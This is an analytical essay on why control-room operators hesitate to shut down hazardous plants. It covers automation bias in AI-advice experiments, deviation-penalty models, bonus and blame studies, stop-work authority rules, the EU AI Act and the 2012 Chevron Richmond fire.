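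The questionnaires showed lower workload with the AI but also lower situation awareness. The paper's results and discussion report this drop in awareness, but its abstract and conclusion say that awareness rose. The detailed results are probably more reliable. Within the AI group, people who followed the suggested settings more closely had better situation awareness, perhaps simply because those who understood the plant could see that the advice was right.

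Lower awareness matters if it leads to mistakes. In the larger analysis, people who rated their situation awareness higher were much less likely to make errors, and training and familiarity did not improve the prediction. But participants filled in the questionnaires between scenarios, so those who had just lost control of a reactor may well have rated their awareness lower because of it.

These experiments offer limited evidence about stopping because neither paper reports any test with wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as the best available, so participants could do well by following them blindly, and checking could only slow them down. In one comparison of two people, the participant who checked the advice against the procedures recovered more slowly and had more alarms than the one who relied on the AI. With faulty advice, the result might have been reversed.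 The experiments show that good advice can help people act faster, but they don't show how often people would notice bad advice.

The other is the scoring, in which Amazu and colleagues ranked outcomes from 1 (the safe state) to 5 (an imploded tank or an overheated reactor). A shutdown scored 4. For the tank faults, this made it worse than letting air into the methanol tank, which scored 3 even though Abbas and colleagues say it creates a flammable atmosphere. The order makes some sense, because air enters as the pressure falls and the automatic shutdown comes only when it has fallen further. But a participant who pressed the emergency shutdown button before any air got in would also have scored 4.

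For the cooling fault, one measure was how long a participant ran the reactor without shutting it down or letting it overheat. Someone who shut it down after five minutes because it seemed unsafe would have scored badly. Participants had no good reason to stop, so the experiments cannot show whether advice makes people less willing to do so. The scenarios also lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, which is too short to test the effects of long monitoring or loss of skill.

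### When the advice is wrong

A much larger experiment did include wrong advice, though in an office task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI", which the researchers had written themselves so that they could plant errors. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect.

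People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the experiment as evidence of automation bias and mentions the uncorrected errors, but not that overall accuracy was no lower.

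Disagreeing with a recommendation to continue also takes more effort than agreeing, because the operator then has to carry out the stop, call people and write it up. If operators respond as the online workers did, this effort will deter them from making some needless stops, but also some necessary ones. Accuracy counts a needless stop and a missed hazard as equal errors, but an accident costs far more than a stop. If the extra effort in the running example prevented ten needless stops for every additional accident, the company would save $20 million on the stops and lose $400 million on the accident. However, the effect in the experiment was small, and nobody's safety depended on the answers.

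The kind of error made a larger difference. Participants caught 82% of suggestions with mistyped or invented numbers, and about 77% of those with numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when the number was in the right place but broke one of the reporting rules. They usually noticed when a suggestion didn't match the table in front of them, but usually missed errors that required background knowledge to spot. A recommendation to keep running a plant with a cracked pipe is closer to the errors they missed, since it may be consistent with every reading on the screen.

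People who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, possibly because it was only 75 pence. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so their results do not show how much the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

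### Experts on familiar tasks

Studies of online workers may not show how control-room operators behave, since operators know their plant and could be hurt if it explodes. Ziadeh and Knoche looked at why some studies find automation bias and others do not. They counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, although their tallies are slightly inconsistent. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their normal work. Studies in which experts did their usual kind of task found much weaker bias or none.

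Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. If so, the laboratory results exaggerate the problem for operators. But their survey covers data analysis in fields such as medicine, not plant control. They also found that bias tends to be stronger when people have to predict the future from incomplete data, as operators do when deciding whether a leak will get worse. Operators are experts on the plant's ordinary behaviour, but few have seen a major accident develop, so their expertise may protect them least in the rare situations where stopping is most important.

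Abbas and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe a nuclear power experiment whose participants were somewhat closer to real operators. They were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new plant operators, and they trained and passed a qualification test before taking part. Software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Advice often improves judgement, and the benefit here was larger than the formaldehyde study found for errors. Like the formaldehyde students, though, these participants had little experience to weigh against the software's advice.

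### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also trust software too little, which researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* says that false alarms often cause it. A related tendency, algorithm aversion, is to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a person's. Beck and colleagues cite earlier findings that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which a tool's early mistakes made people rely on it too little later. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, however, three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. Three mistakes by an unfamiliar tool may be too few to matter, and an operator who has used the same software for months will have seen many more.

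An operator who wrongly rejects advice to continue stops production needlessly. Distrust can also be unsafe, because an operator who has stopped paying attention to the software will miss its useful warnings, including early forecasts that would have given them time to act. The same operator can trust the software too little and too much at once, dismissing its alerts because most are false alarms while taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

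## How blame and pay raise the risk at which operators stop

An operator can judge the danger correctly and still keep the plant running, because they may lose a bonus, a promotion or their colleagues' respect if the stop turns out to be needless. The operator in the running example has heard about the dripping oil, allowed for the software's reassuring estimate, and put the chance of an accident at 2%. That is four times the stopping threshold, but whether they stop depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

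### The deviation penalty

McLaughlin and Spiess treat a recommendation as a default and assume that people lose something personally by departing from it. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, for example, may face a backlash if the defendant commits another crime. The recommendation therefore gives the decision-maker information about the danger, which generally improves the decision, but it also changes what they personally stand to lose, which generally makes the decision worse.

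Let d be the deviation penalty, the extra personal loss an operator expects from a needless stop made against a recommendation to continue. As before, c1 is the cost of a needless stop and c2 the cost of an accident. The operator's own table of losses is then:

| | Continuing would have been safe | Continuing would have led to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | c1 + d | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | c2 |

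When the operator compares expected losses as before, they stop only if

p > (c1 + d) / (c1 + c2 + d)

In the running example, c1 is $2 million and c2 is $400 million. Suppose d is equivalent to $18 million. The operator's threshold is then 20/420, or about 4.8%, instead of 0.5%. At p = 2%, the plant and the operator have opposite interests:

| | Plant's expected loss | Operator's expected loss |
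|---|---|---|
| Continue | $8 million | $8 million |
| Stop | $1.96 million | $19.6 million |
| Better choice | Stop | Continue |

The operator reads the evidence and does the arithmetic correctly but keeps the plant running, which costs the plant about $6 million more on average than stopping would. A penalty of $6.2 million would have been enough to tip the decision.

The penalty comes to $18 million only because the formula measures everything in the plant's money, which matters much less to most operators than their own. Suppose an operator minds the company losing $10,000 about as much as losing $1 themselves. To them, the $2 million stop is like a personal loss of $200, the $400 million accident is like a loss of $40,000, and the $18 million penalty is $1,800 of their own money. A missed bonus of that size is quite plausible. The less an operator cares about the company's losses, the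 smaller the personal penalty needed to make them keep the plant running.

The penalty has little effect when the danger is obvious. If flames are coming out of a pump, p is close to 100%, so a stop is very unlikely to be needless and it hardly matters whether the threshold is 0.5% or 5%. McLaughlin and Spiess find that the distortion is generally greatest when the evidence is noisy, and their model implies that people with less experience or less information about the case will rely more on the recommendation. In the worst cases, people make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one, so McLaughlin and Spiess also consider software that sometimes withholds its advice.

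### Where a penalty could come from

Some of the penalty could exist even if nobody else ever blamed the operator. Prospect theory, a widely used account of how people choose under risk, holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess take the recommended action as the reference point. If losses relative to it count λ times as much as gains, the deviation penalty comes out as

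d = (λ − 1) × c1

With λ = 2, a round figure close to common estimates, d is $2 million and the threshold rises to about 1%. The operator in the running example would still stop. For loss aversion alone to raise d to $18 million, λ would have to be 10, far above the usual experimental estimates. A penalty that large would have to come mostly from other people, such as managers who hold back a bonus or colleagues who resent the lost production.

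Loss aversion also applies when the software recommends stopping. An operator who ignores that advice and has an accident suffers an extra loss of (λ − 1) × c2, or $400 million with λ = 2. This lowers their threshold for stopping to about 0.25%, below the level the plant's costs justify. Recommendations therefore bias operators towards following them, and the products in use today mostly recommend ways to keep running.

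McLaughlin and Spiess expect people to be punished much more for some departures from advice than for others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape criticism because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. By this reasoning, an operator who takes the safer option by stopping when the system recommends continuing should face only a mild penalty.

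A shutdown is much more visible than an extra blood test, though. The lost production appears in the next day's figures, and everyone on the site can find out who ordered the stop. The company sees what the stop cost but not the accident it prevented, so uncertainty about what would have happened, which protects a cautious judge in court, can hurt a cautious operator.

### The model's assumptions

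McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the decision-maker interprets the recommendation correctly and then minimises expected loss. This separates the effect of the penalty from automation bias, which changes what the operator believes about the danger. In practice, both could affect the same operator. The recommendation to continue might lower their estimate of the risk from 2% to 1%, while the penalty raises their threshold for stopping from 0.5% to 4.8%.

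The basic model also applies the penalty only when the stop really was needless. But after a justified stop, maintenance staff may find nothing, perhaps because the crack is in a section they did not open. Suppose a share s of justified stops look needless and bring the same penalty. The threshold becomes

(c1 + d) / (c1 + c2 + (1 − s) × d)

If every justified stop looks needless, s is 100% and the threshold in the running example is 20/402, or 5.0%. That is barely above the original 4.8%, because at such low probabilities nearly all stops are needless anyway. The formula is then the same as one McLaughlin and Spiess give for a flat penalty, which falls on anyone who departs from the advice, whatever the outcome, as the paperwork after a shutdown does. The two kinds of penalty differ more when the danger is severe. A large enough flat penalty would make an operator continue even when certain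 of an accident, which a penalty only on needless stops could never do.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption for a plant is that the operator and the company agree about c1 and c2. An operator who could die in the explosion may weigh an accident more heavily than the company does. If they counted it as $2 billion, five times the company's figure, they would stop at a risk of 0.1% without a penalty. A penalty of $8 million would raise their threshold to 10/2,010, or about 0.5%, the same as the company's. McLaughlin and Spiess note that costs that depend on the recommendation can improve decisions when the two sides disagree about the basic costs.

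Even with the full $18 million penalty, this frightened operator would have a threshold of 1% and would still stop when the risk was 2%. Fear therefore partly offsets the effect of blame, but it depends on the operator being near the danger. An operator who controls an unmanned platform from an office on land has much less reason to be afraid but just as much reason to worry about a bonus.

Finally, the model compares a recommendation with no recommendation, but it overlooks that plants without advisory software already keep running by default. Operators had reason to fear the consequences of a needless stop long before anyone installed such software. The software may add to the penalty by leaving a record of exactly what it recommended and when, which a manager can read when reviewing a stop. Advice from a colleague over the radio is harder to reconstruct. Nobody seems to have measured how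 much of an operator's reluctance to stop comes from the software.

### Do people pay for departing from the advice?

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested for such a penalty fairly directly in a laboratory experiment. According to an announcement distributed by ResponseSource in January 2025, decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI model and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Some managers could see all the recommendations, some only one and some none.

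Managers paid lower bonuses to people who went against the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better outcome. Because they feared punishment, the decision-makers came to rely too heavily on the AI, and the quality of their decisions fell. Such a penalty is close to the flat cost in the model, since it applies even to successful departures. In a plant, an operator could lose money for a stop that had clearly prevented a fire.

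The announcement does not give the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, so it provides no basis for estimating d. It is also unclear what the managers were supposed to reward. The announcement says they based bonuses on the decision, but Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* describes bonuses based on outcomes. If the managers were supposed to reward outcomes, the result is more striking because they went against their own pay scheme.

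A better-documented field experiment suggests the opposite. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the answer. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's evaluation would decide which 30% of workers got a second job at double the rate. For some workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

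Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Looking independent worked against them, since the specialist was told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track records made no difference. Almog also let them choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback. When the feedback would also reveal their use of AI, more than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement, which suggests they were afraid of seeming to lack it.

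The fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate each other, they gave heavy users of the AI lower ratings, even though only accuracy affected the evaluators' own pay. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for such behaviour. In its model, if only highly skilled workers override an algorithm, overriding it makes a worker look skilled. Less skilled workers then have a reason to override it too, even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. The paper cites a study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An operator under this kind of pressure would have a negative d. If d were −$1 million, for example, the threshold would fall to about 0.25%, and the operator would stop too often.

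Few operators seem likely to shut down a plant to look clever. A wrong answer about an image has almost no consequences, while a needless stop in the running example costs $2 million and could easily damage the operator's reputation. Smaller overrides, such as entering a slightly different feed rate from the one on the screen, fit the theory better.

The pressure Almog found also depends on others being able to see that someone followed the AI. To follow it, the freelancers had to change an answer they had already given. An operator who keeps the plant running changes nothing, so a manager can't tell whether they deferred to the software or agreed with it all along. Stopping is the visible choice in a plant, so the bonus experiment is the closer parallel, even though Almog's study is stronger.

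### Blame for following the advice

A recommendation to continue could also protect an operator who follows it and has an accident, because they can blame the software. If the operator expected this to halve their personal loss from an accident, c2 would fall to $200 million in their own calculation, and their threshold would double to 1% even with no penalty for stopping (d = 0).

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, tested both kinds of blame by surveying the American public. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend either probation or prison. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

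Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In the first study, which pooled two samples totaling more than 2,700 respondents, people blamed a judge who had agreed with the algorithm about 9% more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had disagreed with it about 6% more than one who had decided alone. Both effects were small, at most 0.28 standard deviations, and neither appeared in a second study with a new sample. Ozer and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the fear that judges would be blamed less for following the algorithm and more for defying it.

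The result about following an algorithm's advice applies to plants more readily than the result about defying it. A judge who grants probation on an algorithm's advice takes a risky action and is then responsible for a disaster, much like an operator who continues on the software's advice until a pipe bursts. But the judge who defies the algorithm takes a risky action against cautious advice, while an operator who stops takes a cautious action against risky advice. No version of the story has a judge who imprisons someone needlessly after the algorithm recommended probation, so the surveys don't measure d. The respondents were also members of the public, not the people who set operators' bonuses.

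Decision-makers may wrongly expect the public to blame them less for following a recommendation. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less if things go wrong after they follow the recommendation. If so, they may well be mistaken. But an operator who expects the software's recommendation to reduce their blame will accept more risk before stopping, whether or not that expectation is correct.

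Sharing a decision with software may increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. They held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the person in the team. One study linked it to participants seeing the AI as less free to choose its actions.

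These were imagined cases in which nobody could tell who had caused the mistake. A plant's procedures usually make the operator responsible for the decision, so the software would presumably get even less of the blame there.

An operator can therefore be blamed for either choice. If they stop against the advice and nothing is wrong, a manager may ask why they ignored a system that had the data. If they follow the advice and the pipe bursts, investigators may ask why they left the decision to a machine. The second study by Ozer and colleagues found some evidence of both reactions. Respondents who trusted experts blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. When the judge agreed with it, respondents who thought the judge had given up their own judgement assigned more blame.

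These two kinds of blame do not cancel out, because a needless stop is so much more likely than an accident. Let e be the extra personal loss from having followed the advice into an accident. The threshold becomes

(c1 + d) / (c1 + c2 + d + e)

To bring this back to 0.5% when d is $18 million, e would have to be $3.6 billion. In general, the ratio of e to d must equal the ratio of the accident's cost to the stop's cost, which is 200 in the running example. On the earlier scale, where the operator minds losing $1 of their own as much as $10,000 of the company's, it would take a personal loss of $360,000 from an accident to balance a lost bonus of $1,800 from stopping. Losing one's job and facing prosecution after a fatal accident could amount to that much. But a company that relies on the fear of disgrace to balance its bonus scheme needs operators to give that unlikely disgrace its full weight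 every time they face a small risk.

### Production pay in a simulated plant

Pay can discourage safe choices even when there is no automated advice or blame. In *When the Tension Is Rising*, Brandhorst and Kluge (2021) had 166 engineering students run a simulated plant that separates solvent from waste water. The students believed they could earn up to €50, depending on how much they produced. They had to restart the plant in each two-minute simulated week.

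For the first 12 weeks, participants used a fast start-up procedure. They were then told about an accident at another of the company's plants, and that a safer procedure with three extra steps was now mandatory. The safer procedure cut the maximum output from 199 litres a week to 147, and the maximum pay from €1.00 to €0.80. For the remaining 36 weeks, participants could follow the rule or keep using the forbidden procedure and earn more. They knew there would be random audits, but not that there would be nine.

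Half of the participants lost the week's pay if an audit caught them using the forbidden procedure. The other half received €0.80 for each audit they passed. Brandhorst and Kluge set the amounts so that always breaking the rule brought no overall advantage. With fines, someone who always broke the rule would have earned €27.00, compared with €28.80 for someone who never did. With rewards, both would have earned €36.00.

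Whether participants faced fines or rewards had no significant effect on how often they broke the rule, and explained less than 1% of the variation. It also didn't matter on average whether the screen showed earnings as a gain ("€0.40") or as a shortfall from the maximum ("−€0.60"). Earlier experiments by the same group had mostly found more violations when earnings appeared as losses. The researchers had calculated that they needed 360 participants for this experiment but had fewer than half that many, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

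The kind of feedback did affect how often participants broke the rule. After an audit, some participants learned only whether they had followed it, while others saw every step they had taken, coloured to show whether the order and value were right. Those who received the detailed feedback broke the rule an average of 7.5 times out of 36, against 4.7 for the rest, although Brandhorst and Kluge had expected the detail to improve compliance. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who saw their earnings as gains, who averaged 10.1 violations with the detailed feedback and 3.6 without it.

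The detailed feedback marked the steps of the forbidden procedure the same way as those of the safe one. Someone who broke the rule skilfully saw a mostly green list along with a message that they had broken it. Brandhorst and Kluge suggest that participants used the list to improve their output and pay. A control-room display that scores how close operators get to the plant's best performance might similarly make them better at pushing production, even if the company introduced it to make them more careful.

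Participants who felt more tension between safety and productivity also broke the rule more often. The correlation was only 0.18, so tension accounted for about 3% of the variation in violations, although Brandhorst and Kluge call it a strong driver of them. People who had broken the rule may also have reported more tension to explain their behaviour.

### Bonuses without a conflict

In a smaller experiment on the same simulator, Brandhorst and Kluge (2022), in *Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task*, removed the financial reason to break the rule. Half of the weekly pay now came from production and half from following the safe procedure correctly, and participants could earn the full amount without breaking any rules. They compared three ways of paying the 59 participants:

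| Pay scheme | How it worked | Average violations out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Participants kept what they earned each week | 0.67 |
| Up-front | They received €50 at the start and had to repay any shortfall in earnings, unless they reached 90% of both the production and the safety targets | 3.33 |
| Bonus | Their earnings were topped up to €50 if they reached 90% of both targets | 4.50 |

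Violations were 0.81 standard deviations higher with the bonus than with steady pay, a large effect, and 0.56 higher with up-front pay than with steady pay. The difference between the bonus and up-front pay was not significant. Yet participants who broke the rule repeatedly would have lost the bonus, which depended on safety as well as production. Brandhorst and Kluge think the prospect of extra money made people try to maximise their earnings in general, and so made them see a conflict that the pay scheme did not contain.

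Each group had about 20 people, so a few individuals could have strongly influenced these averages. The calculated sample size was 251. Violations varied widely within the bonus group, and its members still followed the rule in almost seven weeks out of eight. The direction of the effect is credible, but the estimate of 0.81 is very uncertain.

### From a forbidden procedure to a shutdown

In both experiments, participants chose between a safer action that produced less and a riskier one that produced more, much as the operator does. The results suggest that a company should be wary of production bonuses even when it adds a safety target, and that it cannot count on fines or rewards for compliance to undo the bonuses' effect. In the model, a production bonus adds a fixed cost to stopping, because the operator loses it whether or not the stop was needed.

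But participants never had to shut anything down. The safe procedure reduced their output by about a quarter, while a shutdown stops all of it, often for days. They also didn't have to judge the danger, because the company had told them which procedure was safe and made it compulsory. Using the other one meant breaking a rule, which many people dislike doing. An operator who keeps running at a 2% risk of an accident usually breaks no rule, so that reluctance would not lead them to stop. However, real operators might well be more careful than the students, who were in no danger, had only a few hours of experience and played for cents.

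Audits carry over least well from the simulator to a real company. The simulator could detect every use of the forbidden procedure, so Brandhorst and Kluge could attach a fine or a reward to it. A company can't audit its operators for stops they should have made, because when an operator takes a 2% risk, usually nothing happens and there is no sign that the risk was taken. The company could reward each stop instead, but that would encourage needless stops. Paying operators the same whether or not they stop avoids both problems and would remove the part of d that comes from pay. Neither experiment tested equal pay of this kind, since even the "steady" pay rose and fell with production.

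## Written authority to stop, and why it often goes unused

A company can try to lower the deviation penalty by promising in writing that nobody will suffer for stopping. This promise usually takes the form of a stop-work authority, which gives any worker the formal right, and often the duty, to halt work or a process they believe is unsafe. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for negotiators, notes that the American Petroleum Institute says, without offering evidence, that every oil worker in the country has this authority.

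The promise works only if operators believe it. Suppose a policy promises to remove the whole $18 million penalty in the running example. The operator, who puts the chance of an accident at 2%, will stop only if the expected penalty is below about $6.2 million, so they would have to be about two-thirds sure that the company would keep its promise.

### What the texts grant

On oil and gas platforms in US federal waters, 30 CFR 250.1930 requires each company to give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task when there is imminent risk or danger. The rule has not changed since April 2013. Personnel need no approval to stop work, and anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. Work can resume when the designated person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed or never existed. That decision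 must then be put in writing. Section 250.1931 requires everyone on board to know at all times who this person is.

The wording suits a crane lift better than a decision about a whole plant. It defines imminent risk or danger as anything that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The operator in the running example should stop at a 2% risk of an accident, but a manager could argue that nobody reasonably expects an accident at that risk. It is also unclear whether "work" includes a process that runs day and night, although the definition mentions any "condition" in the workplace.

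California's refinery rule fits the control room better. It took effect in October 2017, five years after the Richmond fire. The text in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* divides the authority according to what a person wants to stop:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
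- Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit.
- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

A "process safety hazard", meaning a hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious harm, is enough to justify a shutdown. A 2% risk from hot oil easily meets that test. According to the United Steelworkers' guide, the operator does not need management's authorisation. The rule itself does not include this wording, but an authority that operators could use only with a manager's permission would make little sense.

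The employer must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down. A field operator who reports a leak and gets no response therefore leaves a record, which makes the warning harder to forget. After an unplanned shutdown, the employer must carry out a safety review before restarting, and the review must involve someone who currently works in the unit.

This rule may change, but the parts about stopping probably won't. An oil industry association sued over it in 2019, and according to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state settled in 2024 by agreeing to propose amendments. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) narrows some definitions and limits what counts as employee participation, but it adds nothing to the stop-work paragraphs. The amendments had a public hearing in January 2026 and were still at that stage in August.

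Unions have negotiated further rights. At the Delaware City refinery, any employee may stop a job, task or operation in good faith. If the supervisor disagrees, the dispute goes up through the department manager and the local union president to the refinery manager. Under an agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, such disputes go to an outside arbitrator. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work can resume only after the affected personnel reach a consensus.

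| Text | Who may stop what | Who settles the restart | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | Anyone may stop work that creates imminent danger | The holder of ultimate work authority | No reprisal |
| California refinery rule | The operator in charge may shut down the unit; others may refuse a task or recommend a shutdown | The employer, after a safety review | None in the stop-work paragraphs |
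| Delaware City agreement | Any employee may stop a job, task or operation | Management, after a review with the union | No retaliation or loss of pay, even if there was no danger |
| Cleveland-Cliffs agreement | Any employee may leave an unsafe job | An arbitrator, if the two sides disagree | No discipline for acting in good faith; lost pay restored if the danger was real |

The pay clauses affect the deviation penalty differently. Cleveland-Cliffs makes up lost earnings if an investigation finds that the unsafe condition existed, so a worker who was wrong may lose pay, which is a small penalty on needless stops. The Delaware City agreement protects pay during the stoppage even if the worker was wrong, but it may not cover a production bonus that shrinks later because the unit was down.

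If everyone affected has to agree before a unit can restart, a needless stop lasts longer and costs more, and colleagues may press the operator harder not to order one. But this requirement protects the operator from a manager who would restart the plant as soon as the operator had gone home.

### Protection under US law

A worker without a union contract depends mainly on the general law. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to punish workers for exercising their safety rights. Regulations under it protect a worker who refuses imminently dangerous work until the government can investigate. The National Labor Relations Act, which covers union activity and collective action, gives workers another limited right to refuse.

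These protections are weaker than they sound. A worker has only 30 days to file a complaint under section 11(c). In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the right to refuse, but noted that the regulation did not require the employer to pay workers for tasks they had refused to do. A worker may also struggle to prove that a missed promotion was a punishment.

The regulation protects workers who refuse a task that would expose them to death or serious injury, but refusing a task is different from shutting down a plant. A field operator told to stand under a leaking pipe faces that kind of danger. A console operator in a distant building does not, and the plant would keep running if they simply refused to work. The federal safety standard for plants with highly hazardous chemicals comes closer, because it requires companies to set the conditions for an emergency shutdown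 and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. But those operators are responsible for shutting down under conditions the company has chosen, which does little for an operator who is worried about something those conditions don't cover.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, such as a recommendation to continue. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and suppliers must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires companies using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

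Article 14 lets an operator ignore the software's advice or switch the software off, but neither action stops the plant. Other laws and the company determine who may shut down a unit and whether they lose a bonus for doing so.

Many control rooms fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. That could include software in a power station. Refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms are not listed by name, but AI in them can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, and the product needs an outside assessment.

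In either case, the software has to be a safety component, meaning that it performs a safety function or its failure would endanger people or property. A supplier of advisory software could argue that its product only helps operators avoid downtime and that separate safety trips protect the plant. This argument has some merit, but a failure of the software could still cause harm if an operator trusts it and doesn't check the pipe.

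The original start dates were August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

### The unused authority at Richmond

Chevron's stop-work policy at Richmond in 2012 gave every individual the responsibility and authority to stop work when an unsafe condition could lead to "an undesirable event", a much lower bar than imminent danger. Some of the people at the leak recommended shutting down the crude unit, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), none of them formally used this authority. In this case people favoured continuing, and no automated system recommended it.

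The supervisors judged that the drip did not justify a shutdown and called the refinery's fire department, which taped off an area 20 feet square. About 40 people came to the leak over the next few hours. They could try to clamp the pipe while the unit ran, or shut the unit down, and they wanted to see the hole before deciding. Because the inspectors' thickness data looked reassuring, they suspected local damage, perhaps from a support rubbing against the pipe.

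Sulphur compounds in the hot oil had thinned a whole 52-inch section of pipe, which was probably too weak to hold a clamp. Its steel contained very little silicon and so corroded much faster than the neighbouring elbow, where inspectors had taken the measurement. Some firefighters believed the oil was at about 130°F, when it was close to 640°F. The CSB's interviews suggest that some of them would have objected to the plan if they had known.

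Standing on the ground, firefighters first tried to pull off the insulation with a pike pole, a long pole with a metal hook. The pipe moved, so they gave up and had a scaffold built. Later tests suggested that the pole may have punctured the pipe. Two firefighters then climbed the scaffold and cut away the metal cover. White vapour came out, but they continued until the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Hose crews put out the fire, and operations staff directed them to blast off more insulation with their hoses. Managers decided to shut down only when they saw oil spraying from the pipe.

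One employee told CSB investigators that they had said the unit should be shut down because nobody could isolate the leak. The employee then walked away and left the decision to the head operator. Another had asked the managers to stop the insulation job and reconsider, because the leak might be higher up and a shutdown would be safer. The employee was told that this was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. Everybody else seemed to agree, and the employee stopped arguing: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

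Both employees had judged the danger well. Chevron's policy allowed either of them to stop the job, but they only offered an opinion, which a group that wanted to continue could easily ignore. The operator in the H2Tools case similarly deferred to a supervisor.

The CSB concluded that there had been enough time between the discovery and the rupture to complete an emergency shutdown, or at least to get the liquid out of the line. When the vapour ignited, a firefighter was sitting in a fire engine 65 feet from the leak, in what was supposed to be the safe zone. The fire destroyed the engine, but the firefighter escaped through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. The authorities told people in Richmond, North Richmond and San Pablo to stay indoors for more than four hours. Over the following weeks, about 15,000 people sought medical treatment, mostly for complaints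 such as breathing problems, chest pain and headaches, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

### Evidence of reluctance before the fire

Chevron had evidence that its policy was not working as intended. In a 2008 survey at the refinery, 95% of 389 operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they did so. In 2010, 12% of operators and mechanics said stopping unsafe work could get a person in trouble, up from 7% two years earlier. Only 39% said people would stop unsafe work knowing they would be backed up.

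Managers and engineers also seemed to become less willing, as the share who would stop any unsafe activity fell from 77% to 64%. The CSB calls this drop statistically significant, but the 2008 survey included only 47 managers and engineers. In a standard comparison of the two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. The increase in fear of trouble among operators and mechanics is better supported, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about 2% of the time.

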